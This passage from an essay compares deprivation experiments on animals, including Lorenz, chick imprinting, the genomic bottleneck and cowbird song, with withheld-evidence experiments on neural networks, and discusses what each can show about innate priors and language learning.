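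Some of this information came from animals. Lee, Gujarathi and Wood (2021) point out in *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* that the designers of convolutional networks took the restricted pattern of connections from recordings of animal visual systems. Natural selection therefore contributed indirectly to these networks, by shaping the brains that their designers imitated.

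So networks do have a kind of evolved structure, but trial and error among designs can't have put much information into it. Choosing the best of N designs conveys at most log<sub>2</sub> N bits about the task, or about 10 bits for a thousand designs. A hundred rounds of choosing the best of ten would convey at most 332 bits, enough to store about 41 characters of plain text. Designers can also add knowledge, as they did with convolution, but nobody designed the transformer with phrases like "a beautiful five days" in mind. Selection of this kind could plausibly produce general biases, but it is a poor explanation for a target-specific prior in grammar.

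Browne also has an objection to Lorenz that applies to networks. A cat's genes specify teeth that can slice meat, but they don't specify what the teeth are for. A biologist can infer from the teeth that the cat's ancestors ate meat, but the cat doesn't have that information. An engineer can likewise infer from the success of weight sharing that objects appear in different parts of a picture, but the architecture only determines which connections have the same strength. So it is misleading to say that a network with a helpful architecture already knows something about cats or grammar.

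### What fits in a genome

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that artificial intelligence researchers give learning too much credit for what animals can do. A foal can walk within hours of birth and a spider hatches ready to hunt, which leaves little time for learning. Zador concluded that most animal behaviour depends on wiring that the genome specifies, and that learning adds to it.

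The genome is too small to list the wiring one connection at a time, at least in large brains. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or 6 billion bits. Suppose a brain has 10<sup>11</sup> neurons with 1,000 connections each. Naming the target of one connection takes log<sub>2</sub> 10<sup>11</sup>, or about 37 bits, so a full list would take

10<sup>11</sup> × 1,000 × 37 = 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits,

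which is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The genome must instead contain rules for growing connections, such as that cells of one type connect to nearby cells of another. Zador called this limit the genomic bottleneck.

The calculation puts an upper limit on how much the genome can specify, but it doesn't show that any particular behaviour is unlearned. Early behaviour may depend on even earlier experience. Cofnas (2017), in *Innateness as genetic adaptation*, describes the psychologist Zing-Yang Kuo's 1932 explanation of why newly hatched chicks peck. Inside the egg, the beating heart pushes the chick's head up and down, which forces fluid into its throat and makes it swallow. By the time it hatches, the chick has practised moving its head and swallowing together.

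Lorenz rejected Kuo's account because it leaves unexplained the coincidence that pecking is also a good way to eat grain. But the two views are compatible, because natural selection could have favoured embryos whose anatomy gave them the right practice. That would need far less information than a wiring plan for pecking.

Zador and colleagues later built an artificial genomic bottleneck. A small network takes the labels of two units in a much larger network and outputs the weight of the connection between them. They adjust the small network until the weights it generates make the large one good at a task before the large one has any training. They reported that they could compress several standard networks by several orders of magnitude, and that the untrained performance of the large network could approach that of a fully trained one. At a thousandfold compression, 67,000 numbers would be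 enough to generate a language model the size of the transformers that Patil and colleagues trained on filtered text. On harder problems, the compressed starting weights also helped the large network learn new tasks.

This shows that a short description can give a network a useful ability from the start. It doesn't show whether animals' genomes do the same. The ability also came from training on the task in an earlier "generation", not from the architecture, so these networks had inherited something learned from direct evidence, much as the sticklebacks had.

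### Is pretraining a kind of evolution?

Some people compare pretraining, the long first stage of training on general data, to evolution. On this view, only what a model learns afterwards corresponds to learning within an animal's lifetime. The comparison offers a reply to the complaint that networks need far more data than animals. A chick starts with whatever natural selection gave it, and if we don't count its ancestors' experience as data, perhaps we shouldn't count a network's pretraining either.

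The comparison has several weaknesses. A pretrained model passes on all its weights to the next stage of training, so there is no bottleneck like the genome. O'Brien and colleagues trained a model with 6.9 billion weights. At 16 bits each, that is about 18 times the information in the human genome, and a model that size can store many individual facts, such as the capital of Poland. Animals also don't inherit what their parents learned, as Browne points out, whereas a later stage of training starts from the exact weights the earlier one produced.

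The information also comes from a different source. Cofnas argues that Lorenz recognised only natural selection and individual experience as sources of information, and overlooked culture, which also accumulates over generations but isn't stored in genes. Most of what language models learn in pretraining comes from human writing, so on Cofnas's account pretraining is closer to schooling than to evolution.

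Unlike filtering a network's training data, raising an animal in deprivation withholds evidence from the individual but not from its lineage. A stickleback raised without seeing a red belly has ancestors that saw red bellies for thousands of years, and Lorenz thought that such an experiment could reveal what the lineage had passed on. The closest equivalent in a network would be to pretrain it on unfiltered text and then continue training on filtered text, and it would be unsurprising if the feature survived.

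Unlike an animal, a network that starts from random weights and sees only filtered text inherits no direct evidence of the target feature, apart from a slight influence through the choice of architecture. If it acquires the feature anyway, inherited evidence can't be the reason. A withheld-evidence experiment on a network is therefore a stricter test of indirect generalization than any experiment on an animal, but it doesn't test for inherited information, which is what Lorenz was looking for.

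### Chicks and networks in the same room

The most direct comparison comes from Lee and colleagues, who showed chicks and networks nearly the same things. In the chick experiment, from 2013, researchers moved each newly hatched chick in darkness from the incubator to a chamber with two display walls, which showed the only objects it would see. For its first week, the chick saw one computer-generated object turning back and forth through 60 degrees, so it never saw the other sides. Young chicks imprint, meaning they become attached to something they see early in life and stay close to it.

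In the second week, one wall showed the familiar object and the other showed a new one. The experimenter scored a trial as correct if the chick spent more of its time with the familiar object. The chicks were right in 79 percent of trials when the object appeared from familiar angles and 69 percent when it appeared from new ones, compared with 50 percent by chance. They could therefore recognize the object from angles they had never seen, after seeing only one object from a narrow range of views.

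Lee and colleagues then rebuilt the chamber in a video game engine. A simulated animal with a camera on its head wandered through it at random, taking 10,000 pictures for each of the four combinations of object and viewing range that the chicks had grown up with. They trained 18-layer convolutional networks on each set, without labels. The most successful method, called contrastive learning, makes two altered copies of each picture by cropping, flipping or recolouring it, and trains the network to represent the copies alike.

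Lee and colleagues tested the networks by training a simple classifier on each network's output to tell the two objects apart, then trying it on new viewing angles. When the classifier learned from ten of the twelve viewing ranges, all the networks did at least as well as the chicks. When it learned from only one or two, the networks trained by contrastive learning were about as good as the chicks. A network trained on more than a million labelled photographs did only slightly better, beating the chicks by 4.9 points in the hardest condition. Lee and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not more "data hungry" than newborn animals.

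They support this with a rough count. If a brain learns from ten images a second, a chick gets 864,000 in its first day, far more than the 10,000 images each network received. But each network went through its images 500 times, with different random alterations each time. That makes 5 million presentations, close to the 6 million or so that a chick would get in its first week. The similar amounts of experience still support the conclusion, but less strongly.

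A more serious problem is that the classifier learned from labels, which the chicks didn't have. Even in the hardest condition, it was trained on about a thousand labelled pictures of each object, including the one the chicks had not seen before testing. The chicks instead had an evolved tendency to stay near the object they imprinted on. The networks had no reason to prefer either object, so the classifier had to take the place of that tendency. The chicks may also have learned something from seeing both objects during the week of tests.

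The two scores also measure different things. A chick that recognizes its object perfectly may still wander off to look at the new one, so 69 percent may underestimate what a chick can recognize. The classifier's score doesn't have this problem, because classifying was its only task.

The networks also had biases. One was convolution, and another came from the image alterations, through which the networks learned to ignore certain differences. By training them to represent a picture and its mirror image alike, the experimenters supplied the information that flipping an object doesn't turn it into something else. The result still shows that views of a single object, a general bias suited to images and a suitable objective can produce features for recognizing the object from new angles, but it doesn't show that chicks learn in the same way.

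### Hidden experience

The design itself transfers well from animals to networks, and so does Tinbergen's rule that survival only identifies what was unnecessary.

Both kinds of experiment can also overlook relevant experience, as happened with Gottlieb's ducklings and with the brown-headed cowbird. Cowbirds lay their eggs in other birds' nests, so a young male doesn't hear his parents sing, and biologists assumed that his song was innate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Meredith West and Andrew King found that females help to shape it. When a female likes a song, she responds with a stroke of her wing, and the male then sings it more often. He can learn this way without hearing another male.

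Language models can learn from similar feedback. After many models are trained on text, people rate their answers and the developer adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. A developer who filters a subject out of the text but rewards good answers about it may put back some of what the filter removed, and searching the training text would not reveal this.

Cofnas defends Lorenz by arguing that he meant to withhold everything that could have told the animal how to behave, not just one arbitrary factor. This is a fair defence of the principle. In practice, it requires a complete list of everything that could have been informative, and the surprising results with ducklings and cowbirds show that such lists are hard to write.

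### What is easier with networks, and what is missing

This is much easier to study in networks than in animals because a network's input can be recorded in full. Experimenters can't reconstruct everything a chick heard inside the egg, but if they suspect that a network learned the target feature from a particular kind of sentence, they can find every example in the corpus, even years later.

Experimenters can also train exact copies of a network on different data, which they cannot do with a chick. Dai and colleagues, for example, trained the same initial weights on two versions of a corpus. Experimenters can just as easily train a different architecture on the same data, whereas the animal equivalent requires transplanting brain tissue between quail and chicken embryos. All these differences make it easier to find out which cause produced a result in a network than in an animal.

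Animals, however, have sources of change that ordinary networks lack, such as maturation. Brigandt (2004), in *The Instinct Concept of the Early Konrad Lorenz*, describes how Lorenz compared instincts to organs, which keep growing after birth. If a behaviour improves with age, the animal may have learned, or the structures behind the behaviour may have finished developing. Most networks keep the same architecture throughout training, so they can improve only by adjusting their weights to data. This makes the result easier to interpret but may leave out something that matters in a child. Yang and colleagues made a crude attempt to restore some maturation by relaxing the memory limit during training.

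Animals also produce much of their own experience. A chick turns its head, walks around an object and decides what to look at next, whereas the simulated animal in the virtual chamber moved at random. Lee and colleagues suggest letting networks collect their own data by controlling simulated bodies. Even that would leave out activity that begins before birth, like the pecking practice Kuo described.

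The greatest difference is that evolution explains why an animal's biases suit its world. Evolution also affects what we can conclude when an animal deprived of some experience fails to develop a feature. Natural selection does not favour protection against a shortage that never happens. Our distant ancestors ate so much fruit that losing the ability to make vitamin C did them no harm, and we now have to get it from food. Monkeys' ancestors always grew up among faces, so selection would not have favoured face patches that develop without them. The absence of these patches in monkeys raised without faces is therefore not evidence that natural selection played no part in preparing monkeys to learn about faces.

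### From networks to children

In his argument from the poverty of the stimulus, Chomsky treats an ordinary childhood as a deprivation experiment. A network that learns the same grammatical rules as children from similar input challenges the claim that no general learner could do so.

The challenge is stronger the more closely the network matches the child. Its input should be no richer than the child's, and its biases should be ones that a child could plausibly have. Weight sharing probably doesn't meet the second condition. It helps a convolutional network recognize a cat in a new position by giving connections in different places the same strength. A brain has no known way of copying a connection's strength from one place to another, so a baby probably can't use this shortcut.

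Even a well-matched network can't show that children lack a specific prior. An animal may inherit part of what it could learn, because having to learn everything loses it time. For example, a chick with a slight inherited bias towards the right kind of object may find its mother sooner, and natural selection could favour that bias even if every chick would eventually have learned to recognize her. The network's success removes one reason to believe that chicks have this prior, but finding out whether they do requires evidence from chicks.

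A network's failure to learn is even weaker evidence. Yedetore and colleagues' networks, trained on speech to children, failed to learn the rule for forming questions. This gave some support to the idea that children have help, but it didn't show whether that help comes from their genes or from what a transcript leaves out.

Networks may be most useful for deciding which animal experiments to run. Raising chicks takes weeks, but an experimenter can train networks in hundreds of versions of a virtual chamber and look for one in which they can't learn to recognize the object. The experimenter could then raise chicks in a real chamber like that one. If the chicks recognized the object, they would have to be using something the networks lacked.
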